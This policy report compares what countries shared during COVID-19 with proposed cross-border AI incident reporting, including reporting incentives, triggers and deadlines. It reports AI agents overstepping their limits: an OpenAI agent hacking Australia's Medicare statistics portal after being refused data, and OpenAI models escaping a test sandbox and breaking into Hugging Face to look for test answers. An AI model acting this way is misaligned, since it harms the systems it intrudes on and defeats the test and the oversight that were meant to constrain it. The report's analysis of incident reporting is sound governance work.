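# Sharing AI incidents across borders: what the COVID-19 record on vaccines, virus data and contact tracing predicts

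## What countries shared and withheld in COVID-19, and what is being set up for AI incidents

International incident sharing means passing on what one country or company knows about a dangerous event to people elsewhere who may need to act on it. In public health, the binding International Health Regulations (IHR) require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of serious health events. WHO member states revised the rules in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, and COVID-19 has been their hardest test since. There are no equivalent worldwide rules for artificial intelligence. Governments began discussing arrangements for sharing AI incidents in the autumn of 2026, after an AI system belonging to a US company had broken into an Australian government website. Officials and company lawyers who now have to draft or assess such arrangements can draw on the recent, well-documented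 record of what governments and firms shared and withheld under pressure during COVID-19.

### The COVID-19 record in brief

*Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* (Jit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) assessed international cooperation a year and a half into the pandemic and found that researchers had done fairly well and governments worse. Researchers exchanged laboratory data, genome sequences and information on patient outcomes from the outset, and American and Chinese scientists kept working together despite strained relations between their governments. Rich countries, however, secured most vaccine doses through bilateral deals, and trade barriers held back vaccines and raw materials. COVAX, the international scheme of 2020 to 2023 that pooled purchases of COVID-19 vaccines and distributed doses to participating countries, established the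 principle of fair distribution but fell short in carrying it out. The paper attributes the slow initial response to failings in how the binding International Health Regulations (IHR) worked in practice and to a lack of urgency among both countries and the WHO.

The scorecard records the judgements of public-health researchers who argue for stronger multilateral institutions, and it dates from August 2021, before the Omicron variant appeared. The researchers' preference for such institutions affects the remedy they propose, but not the facts about doses and trade barriers on which they base it.

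Five episodes bear most directly on AI incidents:

- January 2020: a team in Shanghai published the first genome sequence of the new virus on 11 January, some days after Chinese laboratories had it in hand.
- 2020–21: governments secured vaccines for their own populations first, by advance purchase or by restricting exports (vaccine nationalism), while COVAX waited for supply.
- 2020–21: health authorities launched contact-tracing apps, which logged who had been near whom, and Singapore's government later acknowledged that police could use the data from its app.
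- November 2021: South Africa reported the Omicron variant, and within days other countries banned travel from southern Africa.
- May 2025: the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement but left unfinished its PABS annex, the part that would set rules for access to pathogens and for sharing the benefits.

A genome sequence can go to everyone at once, but a vaccine dose can go to only one person, and the danger with contact-tracing app data was that too many people would see it. AI incidents raise all of these problems together. A full account of an incident may include an urgent warning and logs full of users' data, and the countries that receive it may need a scarce model or scarce computing power to protect themselves.

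### Why AI incidents cross borders

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers itself) was researching medical spending for the US company OpenAI. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. In the published timeline, the agency's staff first deal with the matter a day later, when they find the email. The government had told the public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported the disclosure in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

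An AI agent can act on any computer it can access over the internet, so its developer, the machines it runs on and the system it damages may be in three different countries. The evidence tends to stay with the developer. A virus makes people ill where it arrives, and local doctors can examine them. The victim of an agent's intrusion may notice nothing, and then the only record is in the developer's logs. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026) described the wider problem from Singapore's perspective: a small number of companies and countries hold most advanced AI capability, and other countries may come to rely on systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect. Ng (2026) reported in *Singapore International Cyber Week* that in October, at a closed-door meeting beside a cybersecurity conference, several governments asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report cyberattacks and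 breaches involving AI systems faster.

### Terms

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The wording condenses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, list the harms that count:

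- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The harm may be indirect, and a series of small events can count together. The definition also covers systems that are not on the market, such as an agent that a company runs only internally.

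A *near miss* is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as "AI hazards", a wider category that also includes circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet done so.

Officials can disagree about whether an event is an incident or a near miss, even when both terms are defined. OpenAI told Services Australia that its agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. An official who treats unauthorised entry as harm to property would classify that as an incident, while one looking for injured patients or leaked records would call it a near miss. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) avoids this disagreement by using one form for both, with a severity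 field that runs from hazard to disaster.

A second difficulty is that the OECD definition is based on effects, as is the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A developer with complete logs knows what its agent did, but often only the victim can say what harm resulted. Someone may therefore have to report an event before anyone can classify it.

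A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers much the same group. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it targets developers of the largest foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that many applications reuse. In May 2026, six companies belonged to the information-sharing scheme run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of them is Chinese, which matters for any arrangement between the US and Chinese governments that would rely on the industry's own channels.

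The *reporting party* is the state or firm that holds information about an incident or outbreak and must decide whether to share it. In COVID-19 this was usually a government, or a laboratory answerable to one. With AI it will often be a frontier developer first, and a government only once the developer has reported or the victim has noticed something. The role can also pass from one party to another. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held it until 10 September, after which Australian officials had to decide whom to tell and when.

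Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people tend to confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, mutual exchange of safety knowledge. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum is an interested party, since its members would carry any reporting duty, and it uses the distinction to argue for narrow duties, but the distinction is sound. One set of deadlines is unlikely to suit both a hotline between two capitals, which mainly serves response and where minutes matter, and a pool of lessons from past failures, which can wait for a proper analysis.

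### What exists for AI in December 2026

A new arrangement would have to build on these, or at least fit around them:

- the EU's AI Act (in force): providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office;
- California's SB 53 (in force): frontier developers report critical safety incidents to a state office;
- the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 (in force, voluntary): member companies exchange safety information;
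- the OECD's common reporting framework of 2025 (active, non-binding): a template for national reporting schemes;
- the G7's Hiroshima Process reporting framework (active, voluntary): developers of advanced AI disclose how they reduce risks;
- the US–China incident channel (agreed in September 2026, not yet set up by 10 November);
- Singapore's incident-reporting pilot (proposed in October 2026).

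Only the EU and Californian rules are binding, and they require companies to report to the authorities of a single jurisdiction. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and reports under it go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (bill summary in CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). If an AI agent broke into a foreign health ministry's server, any report under SB 53 would go to that office, not to the ministry.

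The cross-border arrangements are weaker. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* is labelled "non-binding", and an OECD entry describes the G7 framework as voluntary. The US–China channel has the most political backing but the least written detail. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported the announcement on 26 September, after a summit in Washington, with an AI dialogue due in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the two presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two governments planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

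Singapore's proposal is more detailed but has less power behind it. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong presented it on 28 October to a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, modelling it on aviation, which studies near misses as well as accidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then test secure ways of exchanging it. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary, and that the meeting's hosts, Finland and Norway, promised expert talks but gave no timetable.

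### What "predict" means

The COVID-19 record can support conditional predictions about who will share what, and when. For example, if a reporting party expects candour to harm it and bring nothing in return, its report will probably come later, and contain less, than the agreed text calls for. The record can support the direction of such an effect, but not the probability that a given government or company will report a given event.

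That modesty is warranted because the cases are few and not independent. The same governments were dealing with the same virus and reacting to what others had done the month before. The sample is also skewed. People remember episodes that went wrong, while timely notifications that caused no trouble leave little trace, so the record probably makes failure look more common than it was.

AI also differs from a virus in ways that limit the comparison. The reporting party is often a firm with competitors and shareholders, and attackers could learn from a detailed report how to repeat the attack. On the other hand, a software fix, once written, costs almost nothing to copy, unlike a vaccine. The COVID-19 record is therefore most reliable as a guide where the same motive is at work in both fields, such as fear of punishment or pressure to meet domestic demand when supply is scarce, and much less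 reliable where the outcome depended on biology or factory capacity.

Observable events could contradict expectations of this kind. For example, if the US–China channel opened with no protection for the sender, and one side still used it to send an early, candid and embarrassing report, that would be strong evidence against the expectation that fear of punishment delays warnings.

### The order of the drafting decisions

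Drafters make these decisions in a rough order, because each one narrows the options for the next. They start with what each party gains and loses by sharing, since a party asked to act against its own interest needs something to offset the loss. They then set the *trigger*, the rule for which events a party must report, and the deadline for reporting. After that, they can choose who receives the reports and who holds the data. One option is a common store with access conditions, like GISAID, the database through which laboratories shared most SARS-CoV-2 sequences.

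Shared data need *purpose limitation*, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. The reporting party also needs a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a prompt, candid report will not be used against it. Some parties will still stay silent, so the draft has to leave other ways for incidents to become known.

The last two decisions concern what participants get in return. One is what reporters receive. The health precedent is *access and benefit sharing*, under which whoever supplies a pathogen or its data receives a share of the products made from it. The other is the *access agreement*, a promise by a state or firm to let others use its AI models or computing power, which is of little use unless it holds when both are scarce. The Medicare breach is then a good test of the finished draft. The draft needs more work if its clauses would not have got OpenAI's warning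 to the right officials in Canberra well before 10 September.

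## Work out what each party gains and loses by sharing

An agreement to "share information about AI incidents" can cover four kinds of information, and the sharer loses much more by sharing some than others. A warning may be a few lines of text. Technical data explain what happened and why, and a remedy stops the event or keeps it from happening again. Data about people identify patients and their contacts in a pandemic, or the users and the owners of exposed records in an AI incident. A government or firm may share one kind and refuse to share another from the same event, so a drafter should estimate the gains and losses for each kind separately.

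### Four kinds of shared goods

| Kind | In a pandemic | In an AI incident | Does sharing use it up? | Main cooperation problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Outbreak notice | Incident alert | No, but it goes stale quickly | Uncertainty about how others will behave |
| Technical data | Genome sequence | Logs, analysis of the cause | No, but the holder loses its lead | Distribution |
| Remedy | Vaccine | Patch; access to a model or computing power | Doses and computing power yes, a patch no | Commitment and distribution |
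| Data about people | Contact records, patient files | User conversations, exposed records | No, but each extra holder adds risk | Commitment |

The names in the last column come from international relations, and *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Welsh, 2022) explains them. In a distribution problem, the parties disagree over how to divide the burdens and benefits of an agreement. In a commitment problem, a promise that suited a party at signing no longer suits it when it is due. Under uncertainty about behaviour, no party can easily see whether the others are keeping their word. Welsh also lists the enforcement problem, or free riding, in which a party enjoys a common good that others provide.

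Welsh thinks distribution matters more in pandemics than free riding, the starting point for much of the commentary. A poor country that receives outbreak warnings without paying for the surveillance is technically a free rider, but it gains little if it cannot act on them, and rich countries can protect themselves whatever poorer ones do. The same is probably true of AI incident alerts. A ministry that learns of an intruding AI agent but employs nobody able to search its servers gains little, and its government will probably ask for help searching them before it promises to send alerts of its own.

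An early warning takes almost no effort to pass on, and the recipient can use it without taking anything from the sender. Uncertainty on both sides holds back sharing. The reporting party cannot tell whether others will respond with help or with restrictions, such as the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron, and the recipients cannot tell whether silence means that nothing has happened. Rivals can still discuss warnings. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, US and Chinese economic officials talked about sharing information on AI risks and providing early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

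A holder that shares technical data keeps its own copy but loses its lead over everyone else. The openness of virus researchers during COVID-19 is a poor guide to what AI developers will do, because scientists earn credit by publishing, while a developer's engineers hold the equivalent data as their employer's trade secrets. Indonesia is a closer precedent because it had something others could turn into a product and wanted a share of the benefit. In 2008 it demanded access to vaccines as a condition of sharing its samples of H5N1 avian flu (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014, *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*).

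Some remedies, such as vaccine doses and time on scarce chips, run out, while others, such as software patches, do not. Governments make generous promises about scarce goods before a crisis and face pressure to break them during one. *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*, Welsh's chapter in the same American Academy of Arts & Sciences study, reports that by early December 2021 COVAX had distributed less than half of its target for the year. A software patch protects only the machines it is installed on.

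One country's safety may depend on the least careful country. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) models virus control as a weakest-link game, in which the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone. In laboratory versions, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If all pick 7, each earns 130 points, but a player who picks 7 earns only 10 if anyone else picks 1. Picking 1 guarantees 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2. The players had no conflict of interest, but the risk of someone else's mistake was enough to push nearly everyone to the safe choice, which led to the worst outcome for the group.

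Caparrós and Finus published in August 2020, before any vaccine was available. Governments' later behaviour fits Welsh's account better, since those that could buy early protection did so and left others to wait. Patching probably resembles the period after vaccines arrived. An agent or attacker can operate from any machine that remains vulnerable, which creates some weakest-link effect, but a country that patches its own systems gets most of the benefit. Drafters should therefore not count on rich states to help poor ones out of self-interest alone.

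Data about people do not run out when shared either, but each additional holder could leak or misuse the data, and the harm falls on individuals who have no say in the decision to share. The commitment problem is that a recipient may find a new use for the data after receiving them, as happened when Singapore's police gained access to contact-tracing records.

### The reporting decision, step by step

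Before any of these exchanges, the reporting party decides whether to report anything at all. This is the most important decision, and it depends on four quantities.

- *B* is the aid or other benefit that reporting brings to the party that reports.
- *S* is its loss after disclosure, for example from trade restrictions, lawsuits or departing customers.
- *p* is the chance that others discover the event if the party stays silent.
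- *F* is the added penalty for concealment, which falls on top of *S* if they do.

A party that reports receives B and loses S, so its result is B − S. A party that stays silent loses nothing if nobody finds out, and loses S + F if somebody does, so its expected result is −p(S + F). Reporting pays when B − S is at least as large as −p(S + F), which rearranges to:

B ≥ (1 − p)S − pF

The right-hand side is the loss that the party can expect to escape by keeping quiet, less the penalty it can expect for trying.

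Suppose B = 20, S = 100 and F = 50. All numbers in this example are illustrative. At p = 0.5 the right-hand side is 50 − 25 = 25, which exceeds the aid of 20, so the party stays silent. The threshold for p is (S − B)/(S + F), here 80/150, so the party gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery is at least about 0.53. If S, the loss after disclosure, falls to 40, the party reports even at p = 0.3, because the right-hand side is then 28 − 15 = 13, which is less than the aid.

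| Illustrative case | B | S | F | Reporting pays if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 50 | 0.53 |
| Smaller loss after disclosure | 20 | 40 | 50 | 0.22 |
| Twice the aid | 40 | 100 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Twice the penalty | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| No penalty | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |

Doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the aid in the table, but penalties are less effective when discovery is unlikely. At p = 0.1, the penalty would have to reach 700, seven times the loss from disclosure, to change the decision. Increasing the aid or reducing the loss from disclosure works at any value of p. A draft that relies on heavy fines will probably get few reports where outsiders rarely discover incidents.

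The inequality counts only what reaches the reporting party, so it ignores harm to people abroad unless that harm leads to a lawsuit or sanction against that party. It also treats a loss next year as equal to a loss today. If discovery would come late and a manager discounts the later loss by a fifth, the threshold in the starting case rises from 0.53 to 0.67. But *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) extended a one-off reporting game to an endless series of rounds and found that countries were more willing to report truthfully. That is some reason to prefer a standing channel, in which the same officials deal with each other repeatedly, to one set up for a single emergency.

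The chance of discovery also differs between facts about the same event. Welsh notes that the WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from press reports and from ProMED, an open, US-based disease intelligence platform, and that China answered the WHO's request to verify it. Data on human-to-human transmission came late. Outsiders were almost certain to notice the outbreak before long, but they were much less likely to learn what Chinese officials knew about how it spread, so p in the inequality was high for the event and low for the detail. Drafters should expect AI incident reports to confirm what outsiders can already see and give little information about the cause.

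### The published model, and why better detection need not help

Two economists worked out a fuller version of this decision years before COVID-19. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, treat it as a signalling game, meaning that a government holds private and imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries draw conclusions from what it reports. A working version, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, sets out the order of moves:

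1. The WHO offers a subsidy for disease surveillance, and the country decides how much to invest itself.
2. An outbreak may occur, and surveillance detects it with some probability.
3. The country decides whether to report a positive result.
4. If it does, the WHO provides medical assistance and, at the same time, trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out.
5. The outbreak may grow into an epidemic, which is less likely if assistance has arrived.

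The 2007 version also allows trading partners to impose pre-emptive sanctions out of fear when the country has reported nothing. If R is the loss from these sanctions, the country reports when S − R is no greater than the lives that assistance is expected to save at home. The simpler inequality can be rearranged into the same form, S − p(S + F) ≤ B, with the expected loss from silence, p(S + F), in place of R. Both inequalities compare the extra loss from reporting, relative to staying silent, with the benefit of reporting.

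The model has no F, the penalty for concealment. Laxminarayan and Malani explain why in an earlier draft, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2006). The WHO can verify concealment only after an outbreak has become an epidemic, and by then the country has suffered so much that a further penalty adds little. The draft also shows how large S can be. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food products, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

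Sanctions imposed on suspicion of an outbreak, before any report, encourage reporting because a country already under sanctions has less to lose by confirming the outbreak. Similarly, a government might keep foreign AI models out of its public agencies because it suspects undisclosed incidents. A clause forbidding such precautions would feel fair to developers but could still reduce reporting. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2009), a summary for general readers, recommends more valuable medical assistance and perhaps payments to offset the cost of sanctions. It advises against limiting sanctions, especially those based on fear of undetected outbreaks. This conflicts with the usual view that trade and travel restrictions simply punish countries for reporting outbreaks. The two views can be reconciled only by distinguishing restrictions that follow a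 report from those that apply whether or not a country reports.

The 2007 version adds a role for auditors. A safe country cannot prove on its own that it is safe, because any country can fake a negative test. If a trusted auditor could verify the risk, the safest countries would invite it in. Suspicion would then shift to the rest, so the next safest would want an audit too, and so on until only the riskiest refused. Outside evaluators could play the same role for AI developers, but only if they see enough to distinguish a clean record from hidden incidents.

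The result most relevant to AI is Malani and Laxminarayan's finding that better tests may not lead to more reports. A more accurate test makes a positive report more convincing, so trading partners respond with harsher sanctions (S rises). It also makes the absence of a report more reassuring, so they relax their pre-emptive sanctions (R falls). Both changes increase the extra cost of reporting. But more accurate tests also make medical assistance more worthwhile, which favours reporting, so the net effect is ambiguous. In the 2007 version, Malani and Laxminarayan stress that reporting could fall but won't necessarily do so.

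A country that raises a false alarm about an outbreak also suffers the sanctions, but gets no use from the assistance. The two authors therefore think health agencies put too much weight on tests that catch every case and too little on tests that avoid false positives. A developer whose monitoring software flags hundreds of harmless events is in a similar position if every flag might lead to a public report.

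Rumours and other informal sources have a milder effect than better tests. When rumours become more reliable, trading partners impose heavier pre-emptive sanctions on a silent country that rumour points to, so the country loses more by staying silent. For AI, this suggests that the effect of better detection depends on who does the detecting. Monitoring inside a developer improves its own knowledge but doesn't change p. Detection by victims, researchers or journalists raises p, which always favours reporting in the simple inequality. Funding internal logs alone may therefore leave developers better informed without making them report more.

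Incentives to report also affect how hard a party looks for problems. In the model, a country that does not intend to report gains nothing from surveillance, so it invests nothing in it. A developer that expects only trouble from its findings has the same reason to keep short logs. A penalty for concealing known incidents could even strengthen that reason, because a company cannot conceal what it never learned.

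### What happened when the incentives changed

Laxminarayan and colleagues tested the idea on the meningitis cases that 54 African countries reported to the WHO over several decades. Outsiders changed the consequences of reporting twice in that period. After an outbreak at the Hajj in 1987, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988, and its authorities reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries with endemic disease. A government that reported cases therefore risked having its pilgrims singled out. In 1996, after a large epidemic, an international group began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their case numbers had crossed a threshold.

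In the inequality, the Hajj rules raised S in 1988 and the vaccine scheme raised B in 1996, and reporting changed as predicted. Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5.0% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year under the Hajj rules, and 6.2% more countries reported each year after the vaccine scheme began. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar breaks. The fall after 1988 was much smaller in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks, as the inequality predicts where p is high, because these countries could not credibly claim to have no cases.

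The evidence is stronger for aid than for punishment. When the study uses measles as a control, the yearly fall under the Hajj rules shrinks to 3.4 points and is only weakly significant, while the rise after 1996 holds at 6.6. The WHO also standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme started, which probably accounts for some of the increase. According to the study, though, an increase caused by that change should have appeared mainly in the belt, and the actual increase was larger outside it. The study is observational, so it cannot prove causation, but few other studies of health reporting come as close to a natural experiment. Its results suggest that a drafter with limited goodwill should use it on B.

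### Where AI incidents differ from outbreaks

Governments faced blame over COVID-19, and in 2021 China rebuffed a US request for a WHO study of the virus's origins. A natural virus has no manufacturer to sue, but an AI developer faces lawsuits as well as blame, and its own incident report may be the best evidence against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the effect in cyber insurance, where companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The risk of lawsuits raises S, most of all for the analysis of causes, so the prediction shifts towards later reports that explain less. Some Indian policies try to lower S. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), reports to the planned national AI incident database are to carry no threat of penalty.

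Liability also gives drafters a tool that health officials lacked. Punishing a country in the middle of an epidemic is hardly worthwhile, but a company usually survives its incidents, has assets and answers to a regulator, so F can be real. It is doubtful that F is real at present, because the law cannot penalise companies for staying silent about incidents they are not required to report. *Deviant Machines* (2026) examined recent cases of AI agents misbehaving and concluded that nearly all of them appear to fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

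An incident report can also show rivals what a model can do or how to make it fail. A genome sequence reveals almost nothing about the laboratory that published it, but the log of an agent's break-in shows the agent's skill, the developer's weak points and how to repeat the attack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that techniques for bypassing one language model's safeguards often work on many others. This makes an incident report more useful to other developers but more dangerous in the wrong hands, which raises S for governments as well as firms. Washington would hesitate to send Beijing a detailed account of an American model's failure, and Beijing would be at least as reluctant to send Washington one about a Chinese model. Parties will therefore probably share less technical data than they did during COVID-19. The effect on warnings should be smaller, provided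 that the draft lets a party send the warning first and without the method.

A firm usually knows of an AI incident before any state does, so a state-to-state channel depends on both the firm and its government deciding to report. Each decision has its own B, S and p. If each is 70% likely to report (again an illustrative figure) and the decisions are independent, a foreign government hears of 49% of incidents. The firm's head start also lowers p where an intrusion leaves no visible damage. Both effects suggest that reports will be fewer and later than those governments made in the pandemic.

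Developers' head start is incomplete. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four. It also notes that a dataset from an outside research group, Transluce, revealed activity developers had not disclosed, moving the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested proposed reporting rules on ten incidents and found patterns that show up only in the combined data of several companies. According to the study, national intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors discovered another cluster, linked to Russian military intelligence. Governments may know first about incidents like these, which makes the pandemic record a closer guide.

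The last difference is that a patch is not scarce in the way vaccines were, so a country that has suffered an attack may report quickly if it gets a patch in return. Victims may therefore report more than the COVID-19 record suggests. The developer gets no such reward. A country with meningitis cases needed vaccine from elsewhere, but the company whose agent caused an incident normally understands the fault better than anyone it could tell, and will write the fix itself. Its B may be close to zero unless the arrangement supplies something else, such as the victim's logs or warnings from other companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the similar point that sharing schemes in general need to demonstrate value to their participants if frontier developers are to keep taking part.

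Computing power cannot be copied, so a country that needs a scarce model or a large block of chips to find vulnerabilities in its own systems would compete with the supplier's domestic users, much as countries competed for vaccine doses in 2021. The vaccine record applies to this kind of remedy with little adjustment, and it predicts that suppliers will meet their own needs first.

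## Set what must be reported and how fast

A party that expects to lose by reporting will read its duty as narrowly as the wording allows. The reporting trigger therefore needs the most careful wording where incentives to report are weakest, and an official or engineer with incomplete information and little time must be able to apply it. Public health officials have used such a trigger since 2007, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested it.

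### How countries report outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, the country where an event occurs makes the first decision. Annex 2 to the Regulations is a short flowchart for the officials who make it. A single case of any of four diseases goes straight to notification: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

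1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

The duty to report doesn't depend on knowing the cause or proving that a disease is spreading. At the end of December 2019, health officials in Wuhan had a cluster of pneumonia patients whose illness they could not identify. The cluster was serious and unusual, so two of the answers were already yes before anyone had established whether the disease passed between people. The fourth question fits badly with countries' incentives, because it calls for a report in the cases where the reporting country stands to lose most.

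The 24 hours for notifying the WHO start once the country has assessed the event. Annex 1 gives national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so three days can pass between a ministry hearing of an outbreak and the WHO hearing of it. If the WHO learns of the event elsewhere and asks about it, the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. After notifying the WHO, the country must keep sending details. The 2005 text lists laboratory results among these details but not genome sequences, and Chinese laboratories held the first sequence for some days before a team published it. An arrangement for AI could avoid that gap by listing the technical items that must follow a first notice.

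### One alarm level, and then a second

A notification goes only to the WHO. The WHO's Director-General raises the worldwide alarm separately, by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern" on the advice of a committee of outside experts. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Until 2025 the Regulations had no other level of alarm.

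The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and disagreed over whether to call the outbreak an emergency. Its statement called the choice too "binary" and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its member states' request, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

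The lost week probably mattered less than governments' delay afterwards. The panel found that most governments waited through February, and many acted only after 11 March, when the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the Regulations. The January declaration let the WHO issue recommendations, but no government had promised to do anything in particular in response.

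Member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that already meets the older definition and also:

- has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- has exceeded what their health systems can cope with, or is at high risk of doing so;
- has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
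- requires rapid and equitable international action involving the whole of government and society.

The new level is higher than the old one, but the committee had wanted a lower one in January 2020. The drawback of a lower level is that trading partners might impose restrictions earlier and on more countries. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, rejected the amendments.

The separate thresholds for notification and alarm are the most useful feature for drafters of AI incident rules to copy. Officials can notify on thin evidence because a notification commits nobody else to anything. A draft with a single threshold for both will probably set it at the level that suits an alarm, which is far too high for a notification.

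### What the AI rules require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, all of which include incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws draw on California's, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes all three among the models for a possible federal bill. The table compares them with the European rules and the health rule.

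| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Four listed diseases, or two yes answers in Annex 2 | 24 hours after assessment | WHO | June 2007 |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
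| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities | 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities | 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | "Serious incident", sorted by type | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Published July 2025 |

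The code of practice defines "without undue delay" for the companies that sign it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A death has a longer deadline than a power cut, which makes sense if the purpose is to let others act in time. Staged reporting is the part of the European rules most worth copying, because it allows a very incomplete first notice.

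The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, while the periods in the European code start when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that takes three weeks to connect an intrusion with its own model can still report on time. A drafter can limit this delay by letting a victim's enquiry start the reporting period, much as a WHO request does in health.

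SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm to have already occurred: the theft or misuse of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

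Besides event reports, the Californian law requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These summaries can reveal a slowly growing problem that no single event would, but they contain only what the developer has chosen to assess.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would move closer to the health approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes a 72-hour reporting deadline and four reporting triggers, three of which can be met without any harm occurring.

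### The Hugging Face incident

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was meant to have no route to the open internet. The models got out, reasoned that the test answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems to look for them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI published its own some days later.

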